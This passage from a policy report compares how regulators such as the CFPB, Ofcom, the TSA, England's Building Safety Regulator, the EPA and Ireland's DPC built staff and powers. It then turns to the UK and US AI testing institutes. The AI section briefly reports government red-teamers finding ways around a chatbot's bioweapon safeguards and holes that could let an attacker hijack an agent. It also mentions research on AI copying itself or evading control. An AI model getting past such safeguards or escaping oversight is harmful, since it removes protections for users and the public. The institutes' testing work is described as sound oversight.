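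Setting a fixed opening date worked better than making the new powers depend on having a director. Officials could plan for 21 July 2011, and the bureau opened that day, incomplete but functioning. The director needed Senate approval, so a minority of senators could hold back the new powers however well the staff had prepared. Independent funding did not protect the bureau permanently. In 2025 Congress cut its funding cap to 6.5%, and the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the staff.

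### Ofcom: hiring before the law

Ofcom already regulated television, telephone networks and post when ministers chose it to oversee online safety. It had also regulated video-sharing platforms since 2020, though only those established in the UK. The video-sharing rules were narrower than the later online safety rules, but they also required companies to have systems that protect users from harmful material. Ofcom used what it learned to plan a supervision unit to manage relations with the 20 or so largest and riskiest online services.

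The UK government confirmed Ofcom as the online safety regulator in December 2020, almost three years before the Online Safety Act passed. *Preparedness for online safety regulation* (2023), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how Ofcom prepared. In July 2020 Ofcom estimated that it would need almost 350 extra staff, which would make the whole organisation more than 35% larger. By March 2023 it had 346 people working on online safety and had spent about £56 million. The Treasury let it pay for this out of fees for radio spectrum licences, which Ofcom would otherwise have handed over to the government. Ofcom planned to recover the cost later by charging the companies it regulated.

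Early hiring gave Ofcom time to learn about the industry. By April 2023 it had finished 24 research projects, had another 90 planned or under way, and had worked with six companies to understand how they moderate content and measure harm. But the law it was preparing to enforce kept changing. Ministers added duties on fraudulent advertising and pornography, dropped the main duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults, and announced more changes in June 2023. By then Ofcom had raised its estimate of the staff it needed to more than 450, partly because of the law's wider scope and partly because of the new supervision unit. It expected costs to reach £169 million by early 2025 and had not yet secured funding for its final year of preparation.

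The one benefit of the delays to the Online Safety Bill was that they gave Ofcom more time to prepare its first proposals, on illegal content. Ofcom had planned to publish them within 100 days of gaining its powers, but now expected to do so almost immediately after gaining them.

The UK's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, eight months later than ministers had expected. Companies did not have to comply straight away, because Ofcom first had to produce more than 40 documents, including codes of practice, guidance and registers of risk. It could not enforce a duty until the relevant code was in place. It also had to consult widely, and some steps depended on ministers making further regulations.

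In February 2024 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee warned that full implementation of the online safety law had slipped by a year to 2026, and that the public could lose confidence if the law did not soon bring "tangible" improvements (LBC, *New online safety law may disappoint public without 'tangible' change, say MPs*, 2024). The committee also said most people might wait years to see a benefit (PoliticsHome, 2024).

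Ofcom had defended phasing before the committee reported. According to the National Audit Office, it planned to finalise the codes in batches to reduce the administrative burden on companies and itself, starting with the most serious harms, such as illegal content and dangers to children. Ofcom also thought some people would expect immediate changes, and had prepared a communications strategy to correct that expectation.

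Parliament was partly responsible for the delay, because Ofcom could not finish its codes while the duties were still being rewritten. But the Online Safety Act also left a great deal for Ofcom to settle after it passed, so Ofcom could not enforce anything soon, even with 346 people in place. Ofcom published its first proposals in November 2023, about two weeks after the Act passed, as planned. Duties on illegal content became enforceable in March 2025 and most of the child safety duties in July 2025, with extra duties for the largest services still to follow.

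Ofcom's staffing figures also depend on who counts as online safety staff. In a May 2025 answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ofcom* (2025), a minister said the Online Safety Group had 189 posts in 2023–24. That count leaves out people who work on online safety in the legal, enforcement and research teams, so it does not show a fall from 346.

### The TSA: one year to hire 56,000 people

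The TSA is mainly an operating agency, and most of its staff are not scientists, but it is an extreme example of how quickly a government can build a workforce when the law sets a deadline and leaves the details for later.

Congress created the agency on 19 November 2001, ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September. It required federal employees to take over passenger screening from private contractors within a year, and baggage screening by the end of 2002. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005), by the watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), shows how the hiring worked:

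1. In January 2002 the TSA invited companies to bid for the recruitment work without knowing how many screeners it needed. It told them to assume between 28,000 and 50,000.
2. In February it chose NCS Pearson, which proposed to hire 30,000 people over 32 weeks through its existing offices for $104 million.
3. Within a month, the TSA told the company to set up about 150 temporary assessment centres instead, so that applicants could be tested within two hours' drive of their local airport. It did not analyse the cost.
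4. The company received a schedule of airports only in mid-June. By then the target was about 58,000 screeners, plus a reserve of approved applicants.
5. By the end of December the company had assessed about 328,000 people, more than nine times its original estimate, and the TSA had hired 56,267 of them.

The TSA met its deadlines, but the contract ended up costing $741 million, and government auditors found $298 million of expenses without adequate documentation. One assessment centre was at a resort in Telluride, Colorado. The company billed about $1.7 million for that trip, which produced 51 screeners. The company's president told Washington Technology: "There was no blueprint for this" (*TSA screener work hits $700M*, 2003). The inspector general agreed that the larger numbers would have raised the cost under any approach, and could not say how much the temporary centres had added.

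The TSA's worst shortage was of people who could manage the hiring. When it signed the recruitment contract, it had one contracting officer, who was also handling several other large contracts. Executives on loan from private companies filled many senior roles, but they had little or no experience of federal purchasing. In the summer of 2002, programme managers told the recruitment contractor to keep working after it had passed the contract's spending limit. The CFPB, by contrast, could rely on the Treasury for finance, purchasing and technology while it built its own systems.

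Vetting broke down for similar reasons. The TSA had planned for every screener to pass a fingerprint check and a search of terrorist watchlists, criminal records and credit history before training, with slower checks to follow. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004) found that some screeners started work before the agency had completed the criminal records check. Others stayed in their jobs for weeks or months after failing a check. In February 2003 TSA staff collected more than 500 boxes of paperwork from NCS Pearson and found unsorted forms for over 20,000 screeners, which the company had never sent to the office that ran the slower checks. The agency also spent an estimated $7 million or more on checks of people it had not hired.

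The Los Angeles Times' *Unchecked Screeners Hired by TSA* reported that 85 screeners were convicted felons, whom the agency later fired. The agency's head, James Loy, told Congress it had been hiring at a "wartime mobilization pace", according to Government Executive's *TSA chief says screener background checks complete by fall* (2003). After Congress set a new deadline, the TSA cleared most of the backlog of background checks by October 2003.

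These failures were against a higher standard than the private contractors had faced, because the rules before the TSA took over required only a fingerprint check. At a 2004 U.S. House hearing, one speaker said that the new screeners were better paid and better trained and that travellers were safer. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004) was more cautious, noting that some airports were still short of screeners and that covert tests continued to find weaknesses.

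The short deadline made the TSA's poor contract management far more expensive, but it may not fully explain the problem either. In 2016, with no such rush, the agency awarded a five-year, $290 million contract for recruitment and hiring. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2021) found that the TSA had again failed to plan its requirements properly before signing.

### Comparing the four

| Agency | Order of steps | Who chose the order | Result |
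|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Scientists from 1862, penalties in 1906, safety review in 1938, positive approval in 1962, user fees in 1992 | Congress, one law at a time | Strong powers, often only after deaths had exposed a gap |
| CFPB | Law in 2010, a year of hiring, inherited powers in 2011, new powers in 2012 | Congress, with the Treasury Secretary setting the transfer date | Opened on time, but new powers waited more than five months for a director |
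| Ofcom | Video platforms from 2020, early hiring, law in 2023, main duties from 2025 | Ministers, Parliament and Ofcom | Staff ready when the law passed, but full implementation slipped to 2026 |
| TSA | Law and deadline in 2001, mass hiring in 2002, overdue checks in 2003 | Congress | Deadlines met at seven times the original contract price, with serious gaps in vetting |

People who want regulators to build capacity first and people who want them to receive powers first can both cite the FDA. Its chemists had done laboratory work for 44 years when Congress made them regulators. But they learned to decide whether new drugs were safe enough to sell only after the 1938 Act gave them that job.

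The CFPB and the TSA both had about a year to prepare, but their different staffing needs weaken the comparison as evidence for preparation time. The CFPB needed hundreds of people, many of whom already did similar work elsewhere in government, while the TSA needed tens of thousands. Ofcom had an even bigger head start because it was already an established regulator with its own managers, lawyers and payroll. A new AI body may lack both advantages, because few existing agencies have many specialists in testing advanced models.

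Four chosen cases cannot prove that one order works better than another. We cannot know how the TSA would have fared with a two-year deadline, or whether Congress would have passed a stronger drug law in 1906 if Wiley had published less. All four agencies also survived, so the comparison leaves out bodies that failed early or never received any powers. Auditors examined the CFPB and Ofcom mainly on their plans, before the hardest work had begun, but examined the TSA on its results. A review of the TSA's plans in January 2002 might have found the problems in time to fix some of them, or it might have missed them and praised the agency's determination.

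## What happens when duties arrive before the staff to carry them out?

More recently, three regulators took on duties that needed more specialists than they had. England's Building Safety Regulator (BSR) must approve tall residential buildings before construction starts. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review chemicals by deadlines that Congress set in 2016. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has enforced the EU's current privacy law on many of the largest technology companies since 2018. All three fell behind. The English and Irish regulators later grew, while the EPA's inspector general still listed a lack of resources among the agency's main problems for 2026.

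### England: no building without approval

In 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people. An official review recommended stricter oversight of tall buildings, and in 2022 Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) inside the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Until then, developers could often choose who checked their plans, and they could start work without waiting for approval. Since October 2023 they have needed the BSR's approval, known as gateway 2, before building or altering a "higher-risk" building, usually a residential block at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. The BSR has 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one, according to Johnson and Bool's *Unpacking the Building Safety Regulator reforms that aim to unlock high-rise delays*.

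The Building Safety Regulator (BSR) planned to borrow most of its experts. One of its own staff led each assessment, joined by a building inspector, a fire safety specialist and usually a structural engineer from councils, fire services or private companies. Borrowing seemed sensible because the experts were scarce. An official told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that only about 600 inspectors in the country were qualified for this work (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). But the BSR said in written evidence that these teams took five to six weeks to assemble, which left two or three weeks of the legal time limit for work on an existing building. The BSR had also expected its partners to do more than three-quarters of the work on each application, but its own staff ended up doing most of it.

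The staffing model also rested on hundreds of untested assumptions, and by early 2024 officials could see that applications were more numerous and took longer than forecast. Applications then surged as the transitional arrangements ended. When two private building control companies stopped providing the service, by law the BSR had to take over 50 partly built or nearly finished blocks, without the records of earlier inspections. The BSR's new duty to check inspectors' competence had contributed to both companies' exit, and so added to its building control work.

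Officials decided in the summer of 2024 to hire many more people. Recruitment took about six months, and it took another three for the new staff to make a visible difference. The BSR's monthly decisions rose from about 50 to 209 in August 2025. By then nearly 400 people worked for it or supported it from elsewhere in the Health and Safety Executive.

On 1 October 2025 the BSR still had a backlog of 152 new-build applications, covering 33,670 homes, and 253 applications to remove dangerous cladding or fix other external defects, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data October 2025* (2025). The median wait was 37 weeks in July 2025, by a minister's figures, and 43 weeks when the BSR's new chair, Andy Roe, appeared before the Lords committee later that year. Both figures come from a June 2026 debate in Parallel Parliament's *Grand Committee* (2026).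 Clearing old cases can push the median up for a while, because a wait is counted only when the applicant gets a decision.

In December 2025 the Lords committee welcomed the closer scrutiny of buildings but called the delays "unacceptable" (Tuahene, 2025, *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords*). It had heard repeated complaints of decisions taking more than nine months. According to Designing Buildings' *The Building Safety Regulator*, the causes the committee found were a shortage of skilled inspectors, reliance on borrowed staff, inefficient procedures, unclear guidance and poor applications.

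The BSR put more of the blame on applicants. It rejected 40% of applications at the first check, which only covers whether the documents required by law are there. One applicant wrote that the building complied with the regulations and that this was all the BSR needed to know. Another 30% or so failed the technical assessment, usually after several rounds of questions. Some applicants could not show how their building would avoid collapse. Others submitted computer models in which the ventilation pumped smoke into the fire exits.

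Officials also said they could have met the legal deadlines far more often by rejecting incomplete applications straight away. They chose to help applicants correct them, which made the BSR's figures worse but gave more projects a chance of going ahead. A regulator's record on deadlines can therefore mislead unless it comes with the number of applications refused.

Lord John of Southwark, who works with developers, told the June 2026 debate that BSR staff had predicted at a council conference in July 2023 that they would miss the target. That was three months before they began handling applications. A minister conceded in the same debate that early expectations were "set before operational capacity and system maturity were fully established". Yet the programme to set up the BSR won a national project management award in autumn 2024, and government reviewers gave it their top rating when the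 programme closed in February 2025. Both the award and the rating were for how well officials had built the organisation, and applicants were already waiting far beyond the legal limits at the time.

### The repairs of 2025 and 2026

The government announced reforms at the end of June 2025. It replaced the BSR's leaders, paid for more than 100 extra staff and moved the regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive into a separate body. The most important change was probably the Innovation Unit, which opened in August 2025 and employs inspectors and engineers directly instead of assembling a new team for each building. The BSR also sends batches of applications to private engineering companies but still makes the final decisions itself. In March 2026 ministers added £70 million to address the national shortage of building inspectors and fire engineers.

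New buildings benefited first. In the unit's first year, its median approval time fell from 43 weeks to 22 and its approval rate rose from 39% to 91%, according to Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026). The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* shows a median of 20 weeks by the autumn. The regulator is now aiming for 18 weeks. Roe thinks 12 weeks is possible for a single block but unwise for large schemes, since the same limit applies to a 12-storey tower and to the Shard, London's tallest building.

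People already living in unsafe blocks waited longer for the improvement, because the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) turned to their applications only after clearing the new-build backlog around the end of 2025. Its figures for April to June 2026 put the median wait at 35 weeks for external repairs and 28 weeks for internal works. In October, *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) reported a wait of 33 weeks. The BSR still had 1,687 live applications of all kinds on 1 November, according to *Latest building control approval application data* (BCIS, 2026).

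### The EPA: deadlines without a staffing plan

In 2016 Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals. The EPA now had to evaluate the risks of chemicals already in use, starting with ten, and then control any unreasonable risks it found, with a deadline for each stage. It also had to make a formal finding on every new chemical before anyone could manufacture it, normally within 90 days. Under the old law, a manufacturer could go ahead if the 90 days passed without EPA action.

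The EPA set the scope of its first ten chemical evaluations on time, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). This was the easiest stage, and the agency missed all but one of the later deadlines for those chemicals. When the full evaluations were due in June 2020, it had finished two of the ten, Chemycal reported at the time.

The EPA did no better with new chemicals. GAO found that from 2017 to 2022 the agency typically finished less than 10% of its reviews on time. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, said reviews could take a year or longer, according to Chemical Processing's *Inspector General Report Exposes EPA's Resource Shortfall in TSCA Review Process*.

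Auditors traced much of this to poor workforce planning. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2020) warned that the agency could miss future deadlines because it had not planned its staff and resources. The office in charge of the new duties had last analysed its workforce systematically in 1987. In 2023, GAO found that the EPA had struggled to recruit and train the people it needed, and recommended a process and timetable for matching workforce plans to the reviews the law required. That recommendation was still open in January 2025, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

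The BSR's staffing model turned out to be wrong, while the EPA had no recent model. A wrong forecast is easier to fix than a missing one because officials can compare it with what happened. The BSR noticed within about six months of opening gateway 2 that its assumptions were failing. An agency that has not estimated how many toxicologists its deadlines require will also struggle to tell Congress how much money it lacks.

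The EPA's inspector general said the agency still faced "a lack of resources" and "stringent statutory deadlines" among its challenges for fiscal year 2026, as quoted in Mondaq's *EPA's FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements*. About nine years after receiving the legal duty, the agency did not have enough capacity to carry it out.

### Ireland: a small regulator for very large companies

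The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Under it, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main European office. For Google, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and others, that country is Ireland. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which had about 110 staff at the end of 2018, became responsible for protecting the data of people throughout the EU from some of the richest companies in the world.

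Critics soon accused Ireland's Data Protection Commission of moving too slowly. It issued its first fine against a large technology company under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in December 2020, a €450,000 penalty for Twitter. In 2021 the European Parliament called on the European Commission to take legal action against Ireland over weak enforcement, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, described the country as a bottleneck for the whole EU.

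The DPC has since grown to 295 staff at the end of 2025, and it now has three commissioners instead of one, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). It fined companies €652 million in 2024, including €310 million for LinkedIn and €251 million for Meta, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission issued fines of €652m in 2024*. RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines* puts its fines since 2018 at €4.04 billion, almost four times the total for France, which ranks second. They include eight of the ten largest fines under the GDPR.

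The DPC received its powers and its hardest cases first, and its staff then grew to more than two and a half times their 2018 number. This is some of the best available evidence that an oversight body can build capacity after it gains authority. *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025* (McGinley, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the latest expansion to rising demands and a changing remit, as supporters of granting powers early would expect.

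The fines are weaker evidence of the Irish Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) own capacity than they look, because part of its record depended on expertise and pressure from abroad. Under the GDPR, other countries' regulators can object to a draft Irish decision, and a joint European board settles the dispute. The board made the DPC raise its 2021 fine on WhatsApp, which came to €225 million, and told it to fine Meta, which led to a record €1.2 billion penalty in 2023. Companies can also challenge fines in court, as TikTok is doing with its €530 million penalty from 2025.

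Ordinary complaints have fared worse. In March 2026 the DPC still had 111 open complaints from 2018 to 2020 and another 505 from the following three years, according to The Irish Times' *Hundreds of DPC complaints still unresolved* (2026). McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* reports that the DPC received 16,160 new cases of all kinds in 2025, up 45%, and concluded 11,734, up 12%. McGinley and colleagues note that people had used AI tools to write many of the complaints. If complaints become easier to make, a regulator can fall further behind even after more than doubling its staff.

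Money and staff arrived in England and Ireland, but the EPA didn't get enough of either. One plausible reason is that the UK government could change the BSR's budget and leadership within months, while the EPA depends on Congress for each year's appropriation. In Ireland, the whole EU had an interest in whether one national office worked, which may have helped. Public pressure doesn't fully explain the difference, since chemical companies also complained loudly about their delays. These explanations are guesses from three cases, and other differences between the countries could matter more.

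### Too few staff, unclear rules or poor applications?

A late decision can have several causes, and each should produce different evidence. A staff shortage delays good applications along with bad ones. Unclear rules produce inconsistent decisions and lead even competent applicants to make mistakes. If applicants are at fault, careful ones should get decisions quickly under the same rules.

The BSR had all of these problems. Every applicant had to wait for a team to convene, however good their plans were. In 2024 officials took 16 or 17 weeks to check whether an application contained the right documents. They later did this within five working days. The quality of the applications can't explain the earlier delay, because 40% were still failing the check after it became faster.

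The detailed regulations that the BSR needed before it could explain how to apply also arrived about 12 months late. G15, a group of large London housing associations, supported the new system but reported unclear requirements, inconsistent decisions and some waits of 40 weeks or more. Lord John described one part of the BSR accepting fire doors that another part rejected. Roe acknowledged that the early guidance had been inadequate.

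But a few developers had understood what the BSR wanted, and officials said their applications tended to go through quickly. Owners of occupied blocks must apply for a separate certificate by showing that they are managing fire and structural risks. By August 2025, the BSR had refused 268 of the first 346 applications. Some delays had good reasons. Kennedys' *Gateway 3 delays leave thousands of new homes empty* describes reports that nearly 5,600 finished homes stood unoccupied while the BSR considered final approval. The BSR replied that the 44 projects involved were older ones with "significant safety issues".

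The causes are hard to separate because they make each other worse. Late regulations make poor applications more likely, and each request for missing information can add several weeks of work for staff who are already scarce. The improvement after August 2025 doesn't show how much each cause mattered, because new staff, better guidance and more frequent conversations with developers all came at about the same time.

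The regulator's work at the planning stage suggests that an industry may need two or three years to learn what a new regulator expects, even when the regulator has enough staff. Since August 2021 the Health and Safety Executive has advised councils on fire safety before they grant planning permission for tall buildings. It objected to 57% of applications in 2022, 35% in 2023 and 17% in 2024. Officials said it almost always met its deadlines. New guidance requiring a second staircase explains part of the fall in objections, but developers also learned to think about fire earlier. This duty was lighter than gateway 2, because councils made the final decision.

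The evidence for a staff shortage at the EPA is much stronger than the evidence for unclear rules. Manufacturers told GAO they wanted clearer review requirements, but 18 of 19 representatives found the agency's public information at least somewhat helpful, according to JD Supra's *GAO Recommends EPA's New Chemicals Program Develop a Systematic Process*. The causes are harder to separate in Ireland, where a large case can be slow because there are too few investigators, the company resists legally or European regulators disagree.

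### How failure spreads

People who warn against early duties often describe a chain of failures in which a backlog forces staff to rush reviews or let cases through by default, experts leave, lawsuits follow, and politicians eventually take powers away. These examples confirm the start of the chain, but much of the rest is inference.

Understaffing causes backlogs, and a backlog in one duty spreads to others; both effects are well documented. In 2024, the 50 inherited buildings took up so much of the BSR's time that fewer people were available for the rest of its work. A backlog's effect on safety depends on what happens while people wait. A developer cannot start a new tower without approval, so delay holds up new homes. But residents of a block with dangerous cladding keep living with it until the BSR approves the repairs. The EPA's delays kept new chemicals off the market while existing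 ones stayed in use, and manufacturers told GAO that this gave the older chemicals a competitive advantage. If some of the new chemicals are safer, slow reviews may have increased people's exposure to harm, though nobody has measured this.

The continued use of these older chemicals is, in effect, approval by default. The same applies in Ireland, where a company can usually continue a disputed practice until the DPC reaches a decision. The delays are documented in both countries, but the resulting harm is inferred.

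Hasty review is harder to detect. The approval rate for new buildings in England rose from 33% in February 2026 to 90% by June, while ministers were pressing for more homes. Roe told the Lords that the BSR had not "gone soft" and that applications had improved. Weekly meetings with developers could well have improved them, since many earlier refusals concerned missing evidence. But easier scrutiny would produce the same figures, and only independent checks of approved designs could distinguish the two explanations. The TSA's vetting of its airport screeners is still the clearest example of hasty review among the agencies discussed so far.

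There is little evidence here that overwork drove experts away. Industry leaders did tell the BSR that many inspectors had left the profession or planned to, but they said it was because inspectors disliked being regulated. The BSR also warned that paying more to attract specialists could take them from councils and fire services, which need the same people. A new regulator can therefore weaken the bodies it relies on even if it keeps all its own staff.

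Opponents of the EPA's rules on how it would carry out the 2016 law sued early, challenging three of the four, according to an earlier GAO report. Environmental groups argued that the agency had to consider every use of a chemical, including uses for which companies no longer marketed it. The dispute was about what Congress had meant, so it could have arisen even if the EPA had had twice as many staff. But defending the rules takes lawyers' and scientists' time, so lawsuits can worsen a backlog even when the backlog didn't cause them.

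The BSR has faced a political backlash in England. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd October 2025* (2025), an MP quoted a former council leader who called its introduction the "greatest single burden" on developers in five years. But Parliament left its power to stop construction in place. Ministers have consulted on reducing paperwork for small jobs inside existing blocks, and they plan to make the BSR the foundation of a single regulator for the whole construction industry. Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, asked for a review of that body within 12 months of its creation, and the minister promised an early assessment.

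The BSR has gained staff, money and probably a larger role since its failure, although the theory of premature load bearing predicts that an overloaded organisation will end up weaker. The memory of Grenfell may have protected it. All parties had supported the law, and even the BSR's critics in the Lords did not want to return to the old system. Politicians may be less patient with an AI regulator that starts delaying products before any comparable disaster.

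## What have the UK and US AI institutes achieved without regulatory powers?

In November 2023, the UK government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government founded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test advanced AI models. They hired specialists but gave neither institute power over the companies whose models it tests, whereas England's building regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency had legal duties but too few experts. Three years later, leading American developers credit AISI with finding flaws in their models. CAISI has no permanent director, has stopped publishing its assessments and had little say when the US government forced two of the most advanced models off the market.

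### A British taskforce becomes a permanent office

AISI began as a taskforce, and the UK government announced an initial £100 million for it in April 2023. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's covid vaccines under an outsider who reported to the prime minister. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, became chair in June. According to Hogarth, the department then employed one researcher who specialised in frontier AI.

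The early recruits came from universities and AI companies. Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, became research director, and Jade Leung joined from OpenAI, where she had led the governance team. The advisory board included the head of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, and Paul Christiano, an American safety researcher who later moved to the US institute.

The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 it changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name and said the institute would focus on serious security risks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's research is still broader than its new name suggests, covering not only the use of AI in cyberattacks but also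 whether AI systems behave as intended, whether they could copy themselves or evade human control, and how they influence people.

AISI's leaders have unusually close ties to the centre of government. Leung is now its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director in September 2025. Other staff have worked in the prime minister's office and the security agencies. Between them, the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

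AISI's budget for 2025/26 was £66 million, which its website gives as its yearly funding. DSIT (2025), the science department that houses the institute, planned £60 million a year for the four years after that, up to 2029/30. The total of £240 million is about 0.4% of the department's research budget for the period. The department says this is enough to "maintain current operations", but if prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy about 16% less than £66 million did in 2025/26. The department treats the figures as a guide and can move money between years and programmes, so AISI could get more or less.

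Four years of planned funding makes it easier for AISI to hire people and start long projects. But because the budget is flat, it will have to drop some work if the number of models to test keeps growing and testing doesn't get cheaper.

### What the British testers have found

When a company gives AISI a model to test, AISI's staff measure what the model can do and look for ways around its safeguards. They report any weaknesses to the company, which decides what to fix.

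OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of ways around the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT for biological weapons. OpenAI changed its software and retrained some of its filters in response.

Developers also publish a report with each major model, called a model card or system card, which describes how they tested it. According to Transformer, in 2026 OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. This is good evidence that AISI's testers can find things that the companies' own staff miss, because a developer has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

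The companies' reports are weaker evidence of how much safer the models became. A list of vulnerabilities doesn't show how serious each one was or whether somebody else would have found it before an attacker did. The companies also write the reports themselves, so the public record of AISI's work depends partly on what they choose to include.

AISI's influence on the British government is harder to measure. Transformer's reporters thought AISI had more influence at home than CAISI did, because its work feeds into regulation and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the agency that advises British organisations on cyber defence. AISI also publishes much of its testing software, including the tool Inspect, for other researchers to use and adapt. Sharing this software could give AISI what Carpenter calls conceptual power, or influence over other people's methods.

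AISI's access has limits, however. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and later told *TIME* magazine that it had given AISI the model only after release. At an international summit the year before, Google had promised to test its models for severe risks and to be open about how outsiders, including governments, took part. AISI could not require earlier access, and testing after release can only help to fix flaws in a model that people can already use.

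### The promised AI bill

Labour intended to give AISI a stronger legal basis. In its 2024 manifesto, it promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. It repeated the aim in vaguer terms in the King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned laws. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and make the institute independent of ministers.

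The bill was then delayed. In early 2025 newspapers reported that ministers wanted to avoid a clash with the new Trump administration. By that summer ministers were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed it further. AISI still had no regulatory powers a year later.

AISI has built a strong technical reputation in three years but has no more authority than it started with. This weakens the case for building capacity first and expecting powers to follow once an agency has proved itself. AISI's success may have made the bill seem less urgent, because ministers can point to companies that already cooperate. But three years is short compared with the 44 years that the FDA's chemists waited for powers, and foreign policy probably explains much of the delay.

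### The American institute and its change of purpose

The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards and has almost no regulatory powers. It announced the institute a day before the British government launched its own. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. By the end of the year, the US and British institutes had jointly tested one model from each company.

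President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI in January 2025, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mission closer to the administration's interests. Its new role was to be the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, concentrate on national security, and assess foreign models. That September it published a long evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It didn't need the company's consent because anyone can download the models.

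The centre was still finding flaws in American products that year. OpenAI gave it early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. CAISI's staff found two security holes that an outsider could have combined with another attack to take control of the agent's session. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day.

CAISI did this work with very little money. Congress provided up to $10 million for the institute in its 2024 budget and set the same limit for 2026. Comparisons with Britain vary because sources count the money differently. Transformer includes loan money in its total of about $15 million for CAISI and gives Britain's AISI almost six times as much. ABC News counts only the $10 million and puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget. At around $1.33 to the pound, Transformer's ratio fits AISI's old budget of £66 million, and ABC's fits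 the new one of £60 million.

CAISI has less than a third of AISI's staff, by Transformer's count, but people in the field think it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

### CAISI's troubles in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, with which it was then in dispute. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term, replaced him.

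At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The invitation became public only in October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised a report in The Information, a technology news site.

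In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. The agreements may still be in force. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research.

A more damaging change came in June, when the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The ban does not seem to cover everything the centre writes, since in November it was still inviting comments on its draft guide to measuring how much a model helps its users. But outsiders can no longer read its conclusions about particular models, so they cannot check whether its tests were sound or whether officials acted on the results.

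Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026) and was still doing both jobs in early November. Christiano has also left, and ABC News mentions further departures without saying how many.

These losses matter more at CAISI than at a large agency, because an office with a few dozen people may have only one or two who can design a certain kind of test. CAISI also has to recruit from the companies it assesses, and the removal of Burns suggests that having worked for some of them can disqualify a candidate from the top job. That could deter the people CAISI needs, though nobody has published figures on its applicants.

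### Who decided what happened to Mythos and Fable?

The best test of CAISI's influence came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used a little-known export control directive to make Anthropic take its Mythos and Fable models off the market. Lutnick lifted the ban at the end of the month, after accepting Anthropic's security plan. CAISI did not play a central part, according to 张's report *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

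Transformer, which gives a fuller account of CAISI's part in the decision, reports that Fall had been briefed on what the models could do and that CAISI seems to have tested Mythos or Fable days before Anthropic withdrew them. Officials in the first discussions included Lutnick, Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday.

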